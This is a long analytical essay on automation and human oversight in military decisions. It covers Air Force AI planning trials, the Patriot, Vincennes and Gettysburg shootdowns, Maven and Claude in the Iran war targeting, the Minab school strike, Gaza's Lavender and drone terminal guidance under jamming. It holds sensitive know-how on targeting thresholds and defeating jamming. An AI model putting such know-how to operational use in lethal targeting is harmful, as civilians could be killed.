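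The September trial deserves the most weight. Personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain planned an airstrike, found new bases for aircraft whose airfield was damaged, investigated a strange electronic signal and protected a disabled ship. *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, a release from the U.S. military's media service, DVIDS, reports the result as 97% for the best tool's plans and 48% for the staff's. If these figures are roughly right, the software was better as well as faster, and a commander with no time to check anything would have done better to pick one of the tool's plans at random than one of the staff's.

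Differences in recall may explain the gap. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of how well each missile and jammer worked. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that people under pressure forgot or misremembered these details, while the best software did not. This fits the U.S. Army's drone experiment, where automation helped most because people had too much to do at once.

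Ohlund also acknowledged that the comparison favoured the machines in several ways. The organisers chose problems outside the participants' normal training, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified approximations of their usual systems and data. The company behind the best tool had reorganised the briefing so that its software could read it, which a staff might not have time to do in a war. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

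The 97% is also the result of the best of several tools, while the 48% is for people in general. Choosing the best tool after seeing the results favours the software, just as choosing the best crew would favour people. The organisers simulated weather by hand, although weather had caused errors in July. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good foundation. Such plans are useful, but they need more work before they are ready for a machine to execute.

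The figures and the judges both came from the Air Force, and a service that wants to adopt these tools has an interest in good results. Outside experts could settle much of the doubt by judging the plans without knowing which ones came from software. They would also have to decide what makes a plan good. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) warns against judging plans mainly by what is easy to count. The judges in Las Vegas could check that an aircraft had enough fuel to reach its target, but they could not see how an enemy would react to the plan.

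Later trials have extended the work but have not yet settled these questions. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that the Air Force combined several tools in one experiment in May 2026, with members of the Space Force taking part. *Savaş alanında kararları yapay zeka mı verecek?*, an article from the Turkish news outlet Ekonomim, puts the number of participants at about 100 and cites an estimate by Air Force personnel that they could complete a process five or six times in the 50 to 60 minutes it used to take once. That gain is much smaller than the reduction from 16 minutes to 8 seconds, and may be closer to what a whole staff would notice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that decisions were significantly faster but that analysis was continuing.

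In another two-week trial in July 2026, teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that researchers collected data on workload, and quotes the trial's leader as saying that a well-designed team of people and machines can free an operator's mental resources. Freeing those resources does not necessarily mean that operators understand the battle better.

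### What a person adds to good advice

When a planning tool is very good, a human reviewer may reject more good plans than bad ones. For example, if 97 of every 100 machine plans are workable, a reviewer who catches half of the bad plans but wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones removes about 1.5 bad plans and 4.9 good ones. This would make things worse if losing a good plan did as much harm as carrying out a bad one. But review is still worthwhile for most plans, unless the delay itself is dangerous, because a bad plan may kill a crew, while software that produces ten plans in eight seconds can replace a rejected plan almost at once.

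The West Point results allow a rough estimate of the same kind for identifying aircraft. Assume that the cadets' first answers on the easier trials were as accurate as in practice, at 77%, and that the AI's advice was right in exactly half of the trials. The published counts then imply that correct advice raised their accuracy to about 88% and wrong advice lowered it to about 69%. If r is the share of cases in which the AI is right, cadets with its advice would be right at a rate of:

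0.88r + 0.69(1 − r) = 0.69 + 0.19r

The AI acting alone would do better than the cadets with its advice once its accuracy, r, exceeded about 85%. If the AI were right 70% of the time, the advised cadets would be right about 82% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, they would be right only about 87% of the time, because they would too often keep their own wrong answers.

The estimate probably understates what people could do with a good system, since cadets who had seen an AI succeed would follow it more often. It also treats shooting at a friendly aircraft as no worse than letting an enemy pass. Still, it shows a weakness in the usual argument for human approval. People who are reluctant to change their minds are protected from a poor system's bad advice, but they also reject good advice from a better system. Studies of advice can therefore support full automation for some tasks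 and count against it for others.

The September trial has a similar implication. If a tool plans in under a minute and the staff need ten minutes to check its plan, checking takes most of the time. An enemy who skips the check will act sooner, and commanders will feel pressure to skip it too. Automation that begins as advice can become full automation this way without anyone deciding that it should.

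### From accepting advice to full automation

Under full automation, nobody receives a recommendation to accept or reject. An air-defence operator cannot wrongly approve a target if the battery fires without approval, so the error that Kahn and colleagues measured disappears. Algorithm aversion also disappears, except when someone switches the system off or refuses to use it. But a wrong identification leads to a shot unless someone notices the mistake unprompted and intervenes in time.

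That makes errors of omission the more important kind, and the West Point experiment could not measure them. The closest evidence is the 2022 submarine experiment, in which people were more likely to miss an error when the software acted by itself. Good results with advice may therefore not apply to full automation. A cadet who compares an AI's answer with her own has a reason to look at the aircraft, but she loses that reason when the machine acts before she has formed an opinion.

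The Air Force trials tested software mainly as an aid to people who would make the final decision. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the service's model for turning a problem into a plan that forces can carry out, according to Breaking Defense. The 97% figure applies only to that step, and a machine that did all 13 and then carried out the plan would also have to handle errors passed from one step to the next. If each step succeeded 97% of the time and nobody corrected the failures, all 13 would succeed only about 67% of the time.

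Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) gave four Brazilian Air Force image analysts and an AI system the same ten-question test on identifying electronic equipment. Both scored eight out of ten, but the system took about 7 minutes and the analysts averaged about 26. The analysts did not use the system, so the result cannot show whether using it would have left them knowing more or less about the target.

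The 19 minutes that people spent on each plan in September may also have had value that the scores didn't measure. A staff that works out a plan learns which tanker aircraft are available and which routes are dangerous, and knows why it rejected the alternatives. Bainbridge's plant operators built up their picture of the process in the same way. If the plan fails an hour later, a staff that made it may be able to repair it, while a staff that received it from a machine would first have to work out the assumptions behind it. A future trial could measure this by having some crews write their own plans and others use the software's, then destroying a tanker or closing an airfield and cutting off the software. The quality and speed of each crew's next plan would show how much understanding was lost by using the faster method.

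## What accident investigations show about automated air defence

Accidents are the closest thing to such a trial in real combat, because investigators can compare a system's recordings with what its crew believed at the time. Two American air-defence systems have a long public record of accident investigations: the Army's Patriot, a ground-based missile battery, and the Navy's Aegis, which connects a warship's radars, computers and missiles.

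### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing the three airmen on board. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley traced both accidents to choices the Army had made years earlier. He is an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and later led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance.

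Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, which is full automation with a person on the loop. In either mode, an operator can abort a missile in flight.

Engineers took the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where objects are much easier to confuse with one another, so the Army's first guidance told crews not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles because those engagements were too fast and complex for people to control step by step. According to Hawley, the Army then came to trust the mode too much, while reducing its crews' training and experience.

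The Tornado was the first loss, on 23 March 2003. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the crew seemed to be under attack. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. They had about one minute to decide, according to a British inquiry cited in *Machine Failing*, Ding's study of how software contributes to military accidents. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or included it in operators' training, and the crew did not know that this classification was unreliable.

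Published accounts leave some doubt about which mode Patriot was in during the two shootdowns. Hawley presents both as results of the Army's reliance on automatic operation. But Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Hawley says the unit that shot down the F/A-18 was in automatic mode, so of the two shootdowns, only the Tornado's could have been semi-automatic. If it was, the Tornado's crew died because of automation bias in a person who had to approve the shot.

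After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

About a week later, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference, and Ding adds that Patriot radars could create such tracks when they worked close together and followed the same aircraft. The tactical director, supervising several batteries from a battalion command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the target with its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and hit a nearby F/A-18.

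The new rule required a human step before every launch, which formally put a person back in the loop. But that step controlled the launchers rather than the choice of target, and the person who took it thought it was harmless. Endsley's list of what aircrew need to know includes the modes and settings of their own automation, and the director lacked this knowledge. Once the launchers were ready, the only decision left was whether to abort the missile in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting it. Hawley thought this was hindsight and doubted that the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

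A proper approval step might not have saved the pilot either, because the director would still have seen a ballistic missile on the screen and had little time to question it. The accident is therefore strong evidence that adding a human step does not restore control if people misunderstand what the step does, but weaker evidence about approval steps that people understand.

The Air Force, which had authority over Patriot's engagements, then tightened control by prohibiting batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley considered this impractical against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too soon for a battery to ask permission, and wrote that it effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop, so the rule was never tested against one.

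Hawley warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. An Army investigator later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. This supports the research on monitoring and complacency behind his warning, because he made the prediction before the accidents. But Hawley accepts that such research predicts the kinds of error people will make much better than it predicts how many they will make or when.

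### Why an accurate system can produce mostly false targets

A system that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong about most of its targets if real targets are rare. Suppose that 4,000 friendly aircraft fly past a battery for every enemy missile, as could happen when one side controls the air. If the software mistakes 0.1% of the aircraft for missiles, it produces four false targets for each real one. Even if it detects every missile, only 20% of its targets are genuine. To produce one false target for every ten real ones, it could mistake no more than one aircraft in 40,000 for a missile.

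An operator can improve these figures. If the operator rejects 90% of the false targets and accepts 95% of the real ones, the battery fires at 0.4 friendly aircraft for every 0.95 missiles, so about 70% of its shots are correct. However, one missile in twenty now gets through. The operator also needs information that the software has not used, such as a flight plan or a radio call.

Hawley counts 11 ballistic-missile engagements by Patriot in 2003, two of which hit friendly aircraft. Ding gives a higher share, 25% of 12 engagements, but he includes an incident in which the Patriot did not fire. Its radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery.

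Two of Patriot's 11 engagements were mistakes, or 18%. But if 4,000 friendly aircraft flew past for each of the other nine engagements, Patriot made two mistakes in 36,000 chances, or about 0.006%. The comparison is rough because the second accident began with a track that was not an aircraft. It does explain how crews could work with Patriot for weeks, see it make almost no mistakes, and still be wrong to trust its instructions to fire.

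### What happened on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing about 290 people. In one common account, Aegis misidentified the aircraft and the crew trusted the identification. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew failed to recognise this.

The best evidence is in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The investigators had the ship's recordings, which showed each aircraft's movements and which buttons the operators had pressed. They could set these beside the crew's testimony:

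| Time (UTC) | The airliner | The crew of the *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|
| 6:47 | Took off and appeared on radar 47 nautical miles away | Were already fighting Iranian gunboats |
| 6:50 | Was flying along its normal route | Heard a report that it was an F-14 fighter |
| 6:51 | Came within 28 miles | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 6:52 | Reached 20 miles, climbing through 10,000 feet | Held fire, because they had detected no fighter radar |
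| 6:53 | Came within about 15 miles, still climbing | Heard that it was descending, and the captain decided to fire |
| 6:54 | Was at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Fired two missiles |

The F-14 label came from a crew member. Aircraft answer electronic requests for identification with codes. The airliner was sending a Mode III code, which both civilian and military aircraft use. The ship's identification supervisor, working at a separate indicator, briefly saw a Mode II code, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had aimed his request at the airport, which the Iranian air force also used, and the equipment did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. Investigators considered it plausible that the reply came from a military aircraft on the ground and that the weather carried it further than usual. Snopes, a fact-checking site, says that no console showed a Mode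 II code. This matches the Aegis recordings for the airliner but does not account for the supervisor's indicator.

The report that the aircraft was descending also came from a person. The tactical information coordinator repeatedly called out a falling altitude, although his own console would have shown a climb. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed this on without checking his own console. He later testified that he "had no reason to doubt" his colleagues.

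The official record therefore supports neither popular version. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that the Navy had never claimed Aegis could identify types of aircraft. Aegis recorded the airliner's code and climb correctly. The crew had this information but acted on one another's spoken reports, which means they put too much trust in people rather than in the machine.

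Some of the confusion began with Crowe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he first announced that the aircraft was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The investigation found that it was climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed.

Nobody has settled why the coordinator reported a descent. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress and a firm belief in an attack led him to reject information that did not fit that belief. Ding describes another theory, in which Aegis gave the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for an American aircraft landing on a carrier. A crew member who asked about the old number would then have received accurate data about the American aircraft. A simpler possibility is that someone mistook the falling distance for a falling altitude.

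Senior officers also disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield, had not answered warnings and could still have attacked from its actual height. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS *Stark*, and the Navy had since told captains not to wait for an attacker to fire first.

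The *Vincennes* accident shows that a person can have correct data, several advisers and the final decision, and still not understand the situation. It is not evidence that full automation reduces awareness, because the captain turned the firing key himself. Automating more of the information might have helped. The ship's large screens could not show changing altitude, and Crowe recommended adding an indication of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. But a program that made the decision to fire could also have fired if it treated any aircraft from that airfield that did not answer as hostile.

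### How the Army and Navy used similar systems

Kahn and colleagues compared the two services because Patriot and Aegis can automate much the same work:

| | Army Patriot | Navy Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying tracks | One automatic mode | Separate functions that the crew can turn on one at a time |
| Proposing targets | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" |
| Firing unless a person stops it | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" |
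| Official preference | Automatic mode by default, in guidance from 2002 | Decisions by people |
| Training and staffing | Drills that critics called rote | Several qualified sailors to identify each track |

In their view, the Army's choices encouraged operators to trust Patriot without question, while the Navy's encouraged sailors to rely on their own judgement. Hawley's experience supports the claim about the Army. He wrote that a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated in any mode, because the crew will approve whatever the system proposes.

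The evidence about the Navy is less convincing. Kahn and colleagues illustrate the Navy's scepticism with a training manual, but it dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, so it is not evidence of what that crew had learned. The manual warned that identification equipment might be faulty, yet it told sailors to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and they received no correct reply. A crew can therefore distrust its equipment and be just as ready to fire as one that trusts it.

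The *Vincennes* also had weaknesses of its own. It had deployed at short notice and missed two exercises designed for ships going to the Middle East. The captain had moved his best air-defence officer to sit beside him, which left an inexperienced officer in that man's usual position. Crist thought this had removed a check on the information reaching the captain.

One accident from each service cannot show which had the better approach. The Patriot crews were watching for missiles on land during an invasion, while the *Vincennes* was in a gun battle on a busy air route. The comparison does show that acquiring a system does not determine how much work people will leave to it. Kahn and colleagues reasonably conclude that forces should review their doctrine and training whenever they change what a system can do.

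### The USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman*. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had attacked the American ships earlier that night. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit and was rescued. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire.

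The Navy's 152-page investigation, published a year later, concluded that the captain "had low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes what else had gone wrong. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft had failed repeatedly during the deployment, but the sailors on duty did not know it was failing that night. The data link for sharing aircraft positions had dropped out many times. Because a helicopter was landing, the crew had reduced the cruiser's radar coverage until shortly before the shots. The radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead was also faulty. The *Gettysburg*'s crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

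A hypothetical example shows why it mattered that the crew did not know about the identification fault. Suppose ten friendly aircraft return for every enemy missile. If the equipment works and misses only 1% of friendly aircraft, an approaching object that sends no friendly reply is a missile about 91% of the time. If the equipment misses half of them, such an object is a missile only about 17% of the time. The screen looks the same in both cases, so operators can interpret it correctly only if they know how well their equipment is working.

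The investigators also blamed the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense (2025). This is closer to automation bias than anything that happened on the *Vincennes*. But the investigators put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available on board.

The *Gettysburg* had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and its crew had not helped to plan that night's attack on Yemen. If they had, they would have been more likely to know when the aircraft were due back. This supports the idea that people understand a situation better when they have worked on it. But the crew missed the planning because their ship was elsewhere, not because a machine had done it for them.

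The phrase "low situational awareness" also needs care, because the investigators judged the captain's awareness when they already knew he had made the wrong decision. They had no comparable records of captains who understood just as little but did not fire, so the finding describes what was missing that night without showing how often such gaps lead to a shootdown.

### Procurement as a rival explanation

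Ding, a political scientist, argues that investigators look at the wrong people, because the critical mistakes happen years before the accident, when officials and contractors decide what the software will do. The U.S. military has usually bought software by the waterfall method, which fixes the requirements first, then designs, builds and tests the system in that order. The people who will use the system comment mainly at the end, when major changes are expensive.

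His best evidence on the *Vincennes* comes from Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s for its main contractor, RCA. Jaffe remembers arguing fiercely for a display of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without it, operators had to compare altitudes from different moments, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. His account dates from long afterwards, but it fits the official record well. Crowe asked for a similar display after the shootdown, although the investigators never mentioned RCA.

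Patriot's poor performance in identifying friendly aircraft had already appeared in training exercises. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said it was puzzled that this had never led to a thorough fix. Hawley blames training and doctrine but also agrees with much of Ding's argument. He wrote that by the time the Army tested a system with real crews, the Army had little freedom left to change the design.

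In Ding's third case, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore on 21 August 2017, and ten sailors died in the collision. About an hour earlier, the captain had switched the ship's navigation system to its backup mode, which let crew members at different stations take over the steering. The crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller. On other occasions, sailors had regularly disabled the touch-screen controls to avoid changing course by accident. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the design had made the operators' errors more likely.

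The Navy put more of the blame on the crew. Its report, reproduced in gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Releases Report on Preventable USS Fitzgerald and USS John S*, listed a loss of situational awareness among the causes. It found that nobody on the bridge was properly trained to use the controls after a steering failure, and that the captain had rejected advice to bring in a larger specialist team earlier. The Hudson Institute's *What We Learned from the Navy's Collision Inquiries* likewise called the collision a story of human failure.

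These explanations are compatible, since a confusing control panel is more dangerous with an untrained crew. Like the tactical director in Iraq, the *McCain*'s crew did not understand the state of their own machine. The dispute is mainly about the remedy. If Ding is right, forces should spend less effort on reprimands and more on letting operators try out software while engineers can still change it, but they would not necessarily have to automate less.

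Ding also tests his argument against a successful case. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the Air Force planned flights with software that its own development unit, Kessel Run, had built through repeated trials with users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the team repaired it within 12 hours. This shows the value of keeping engineers in touch with users, but a planning tool that stops working poses a different danger from a missile battery that selects the wrong target.

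Three accidents and one success are also too few to show how much the waterfall method increases the risk. The method was standard, so many systems with good safety records were presumably developed with it too. The method cannot explain why one crew had an accident when others with the same equipment did not. A Navy officer told TWZ that the identification fault on the *Gettysburg* existed across the fleet, and more than 30 American warships had taken part in those operations. Bad software may have made such a mistake likely somewhere in the fleet, while weak training and too little time with the carrier made it more likely on that ship.

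### What accident files leave out

Investigations follow serious failures, so they leave out the times when a battery correctly ignored airliners and destroyed a real missile. Near misses also tend to go uninvestigated. Hawley mentions several reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991, but they remained anecdotes because no aircraft was lost.

As a result, the number of accidents in each mode is weak evidence of which mode is safer. Suppose batteries have two accidents in 100 nights in automatic mode and one in ten nights in semi-automatic mode. Automatic mode then has twice as many accidents, although the accident rate per night is five times as high in semi-automatic mode.

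Failures to fire can also kill more people than wrong shots, so a force that judged automation only by its friendly-fire accidents would miss the larger loss. In February 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a ballistic missile that hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. Patriot's wrong shots in 2003 killed three people. Ding recounts that the computer at Dhahran had run for so long that a timing error made its tracking inaccurate. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they assumed that no crew would run the computer for so long.

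Figures on successful automatic engagements would help correct this bias, but the available counts are hard to use. Hawley's figures imply that nine Patriot engagements in 2003 did not hit friendly aircraft, but he does not say how many of the nine destroyed their targets or how many took place in automatic mode. The record from 1991 is even less certain. Kahn and colleagues describe it as consistently successful, while Hawley declines to judge it and cites scientists who doubted that Patriot had destroyed many missiles.

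A fair comparison of automatic and semi-automatic modes would need the hours spent in each, how many friendly and hostile objects flew past, and how often the battery correctly fired or held fire. It would also need to account for the type of attack. Hawley still supports near-autonomous operation against large numbers of ballistic missiles arriving together, because people approving each shot could not keep up. If crews followed this advice, they would use automatic mode in the most dangerous raids, and its results might look worse than those of semi-automatic mode even if it had saved more lives.

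## What recent wars show about automated targeting and drones

Unlike accident investigations, which leave out the times when a system worked, reports from recent wars emphasize successes. Officials and manufacturers publish how many targets they hit and how quickly, but little that an outsider could check. Anyone who wants to know what the operators understood has to rely on leaks, interviews and inference.

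Most of the software in these reports is decision support, although some drones finish an attack by themselves:

| System | What the machine does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System (United States, in Iran) | Gathers and analyses data, ranks targets, suggests weapons | Selects targets and orders strikes |
| Lavender (Israel, in Gaza) | Searches records and proposes people as suspected combatants | Approves or rejects each proposal |
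| Delta (Ukraine) | Combines reports from many units and makes recommendations | Decides what to do about them |
| Drone with automatic final guidance (Ukraine) | Follows a marked target and steers into it | Finds and marks the target |

A person has to act before each of these attacks can begin, so none of the systems automates the whole task. It is harder to establish how much judgement that person exercises.

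### From sensor to commander in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners used the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. The system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system is used to find and strike targets. Maven takes in drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition software draws boxes around possible targets, and analysts check the labels. The targets appear on a single map alongside friendly forces. When a user picks one,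 an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit it, and the user can compare their distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

Since late 2024 Maven has also included Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After an attack, it could process damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets and supplied their coordinates.

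Maven therefore did much of the gathering and analysis, and part of the choosing. Defense One (2026) lists the surrounding steps. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets with weapons, a lawyer advises the commander, planners turn the results into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders. Maven shortens at least some of these steps, but Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, also said people always make the final decision.

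The shared map could well improve a commander's awareness. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people used to move information by hand between eight or nine systems. An officer who sees radar and drone reports on the same map can notice when they disagree, which is difficult on separate terminals. But Stanley was speaking at Palantir's own conference and describing what the screen displays, and nobody has published a test of what officers understood after looking at it.

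The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* describes a tool that took about 15 seconds to summarize the previous 24 hours for the head of U.S. Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo. The official said this used to take four or five people several hours. The commander now gets the news sooner, but those people no longer learn it by compiling the summary.

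### How many targets, and how fast

American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures come from the government that carried out the strikes, and they are good evidence of the campaign's speed but not of whether the targets were correctly chosen.

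They also don't show how much of the speed came from Maven. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while Admiral Cooper called it nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, long before Project Maven. The two may be counting different things, but the number of aircraft and missiles available also limits how many targets a force can hit in a day.

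A column on the Kurdish news site Rudaw, citing the Washington Post, put Maven's capacity at 5,000 targets a day, up from fewer than 100 before AI. CSIS cites an unnamed official who said that image recognition made targeting ten times faster and language models made it five times faster again. Multiplying 100 by ten and then by five gives 5,000, so the figure may come from combining those estimates rather than from a count of targets.

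### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. By 2017 walls separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a soccer pitch and play markings, but the site was still classified in American records as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main target database.

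No published inquiry has tied the error to Maven, but unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the newspaper that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding errors in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

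If the officials are right, this was automation bias, because the staff took the absence of a warning to mean that the record was sound. Like the Patriot director who ordered the launchers to ready, they misunderstood what their own system would do.

The officials also said that orders for an overwhelming first day left little time to finalise targets, and that staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the target-list work that had once taken hours. They said the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian harm prevention team from ten people to one, and that nobody from that team reviewed the site. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years.

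Earlier accounts put less weight on AI. In March officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed it to a probable intelligence error in the target list. These accounts are compatible with the later one. People failed to update the record, and reliance on Maven may help explain why nobody caught the mistake.

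It is uncertain whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Staff working by hand would have used the same outdated database, but they would have taken longer and might have looked at a recent image. Software with access to the analyst's note could have raised an alarm, which is an argument for connecting more systems. The Decoder describes the gaps between systems as a problem that AI is supposed to solve.

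Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already found some. It may prevent another such strike, but it could also make staff more complacent.

The internal report could settle some of this. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials intended to delay it until after the elections. In late November, Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a newsletter about Palantir, cited legal scholars who wrote that the United States had still not acknowledged the strike. In September, United Nations investigators published their finding that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. That failure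 would be just as serious if people had compiled the list by hand.

Minab may be evidence of harm from decision support under severe time pressure, but not from full automation, because people at several stages could have removed the school from the list.

### Lavender and the twenty-second review in Gaza

Israel's Lavender system searches databases for suspected combatants in Gaza and recommends people as targets. The best-known criticism of Israel's targeting there concerns the review of these recommendations. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, an article from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, repeats reports that some decisions took as little as 20 seconds and that in practice the reviewer only confirmed that the person was male.

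Kahn and colleagues call the reports that Lavender's users had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect", citing a 2024 article by Dwoskin. They write that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. Both versions come from press reports, and neither includes a record of how long reviewers spent on each case.

If commanders' choice of confidence level was what mattered, an invented example shows how much depends on it. Suppose software scores 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 are combatants. With a strict threshold, it selects 60% of the combatants and 0.1% of everyone else:

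Strict threshold: 1,200 combatants and 98 others, so 92% of the list is correct.

With a looser threshold, it selects 90% of the combatants and 2% of everyone else:

Looser threshold: 1,800 combatants and 1,960 others, so 48% of the list is correct.

A commander who loosens the threshold adds 600 combatants and 1,862 non-combatants to the list. Checking only that each person is male would do little to correct this. Even if all the combatants were men and half of the people wrongly selected were women, 980 non-combatant men would remain on the list, making up about 35% of the names left.

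Reviewers given ten minutes instead of 20 seconds would do no better if all they could examine was the software's score. To judge reviewers' awareness, an investigator would need to know what the reviewers could see about each person, whether they knew which threshold their commanders had set, and how often they rejected a name. Without that information, an investigator cannot tell whether Lavender supported human decisions or people were formally approving decisions the software had made.

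### Why jamming favours automatic guidance

Many small drones in Ukraine depend on two radio links, one that carries live video to the pilot and one that carries steering commands back. Jammers broadcast noise on the same frequencies, and armies place them near the troops and vehicles that drones are likely to attack.

In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone, a jammer is 500 metres from it, and both transmit with equal power, the jamming reaches the drone (10,000 ÷ 500)² = 400 times as strongly as the pilot's commands. At 100 metres from the jammer, it is about 10,000 times as strong. Pilots can change frequencies or use better antennas, but the disadvantage still grows as the drone gets closer to the jammer. Hills, trees and buildings may also block the pilot's signal when the drone descends.

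With automatic guidance, the drone doesn't need a link at this point. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen while the picture is still good. Software on the drone then compares each new image with the last, keeps the marked object in the centre and steers towards it. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds, possibly without any input from the pilot.

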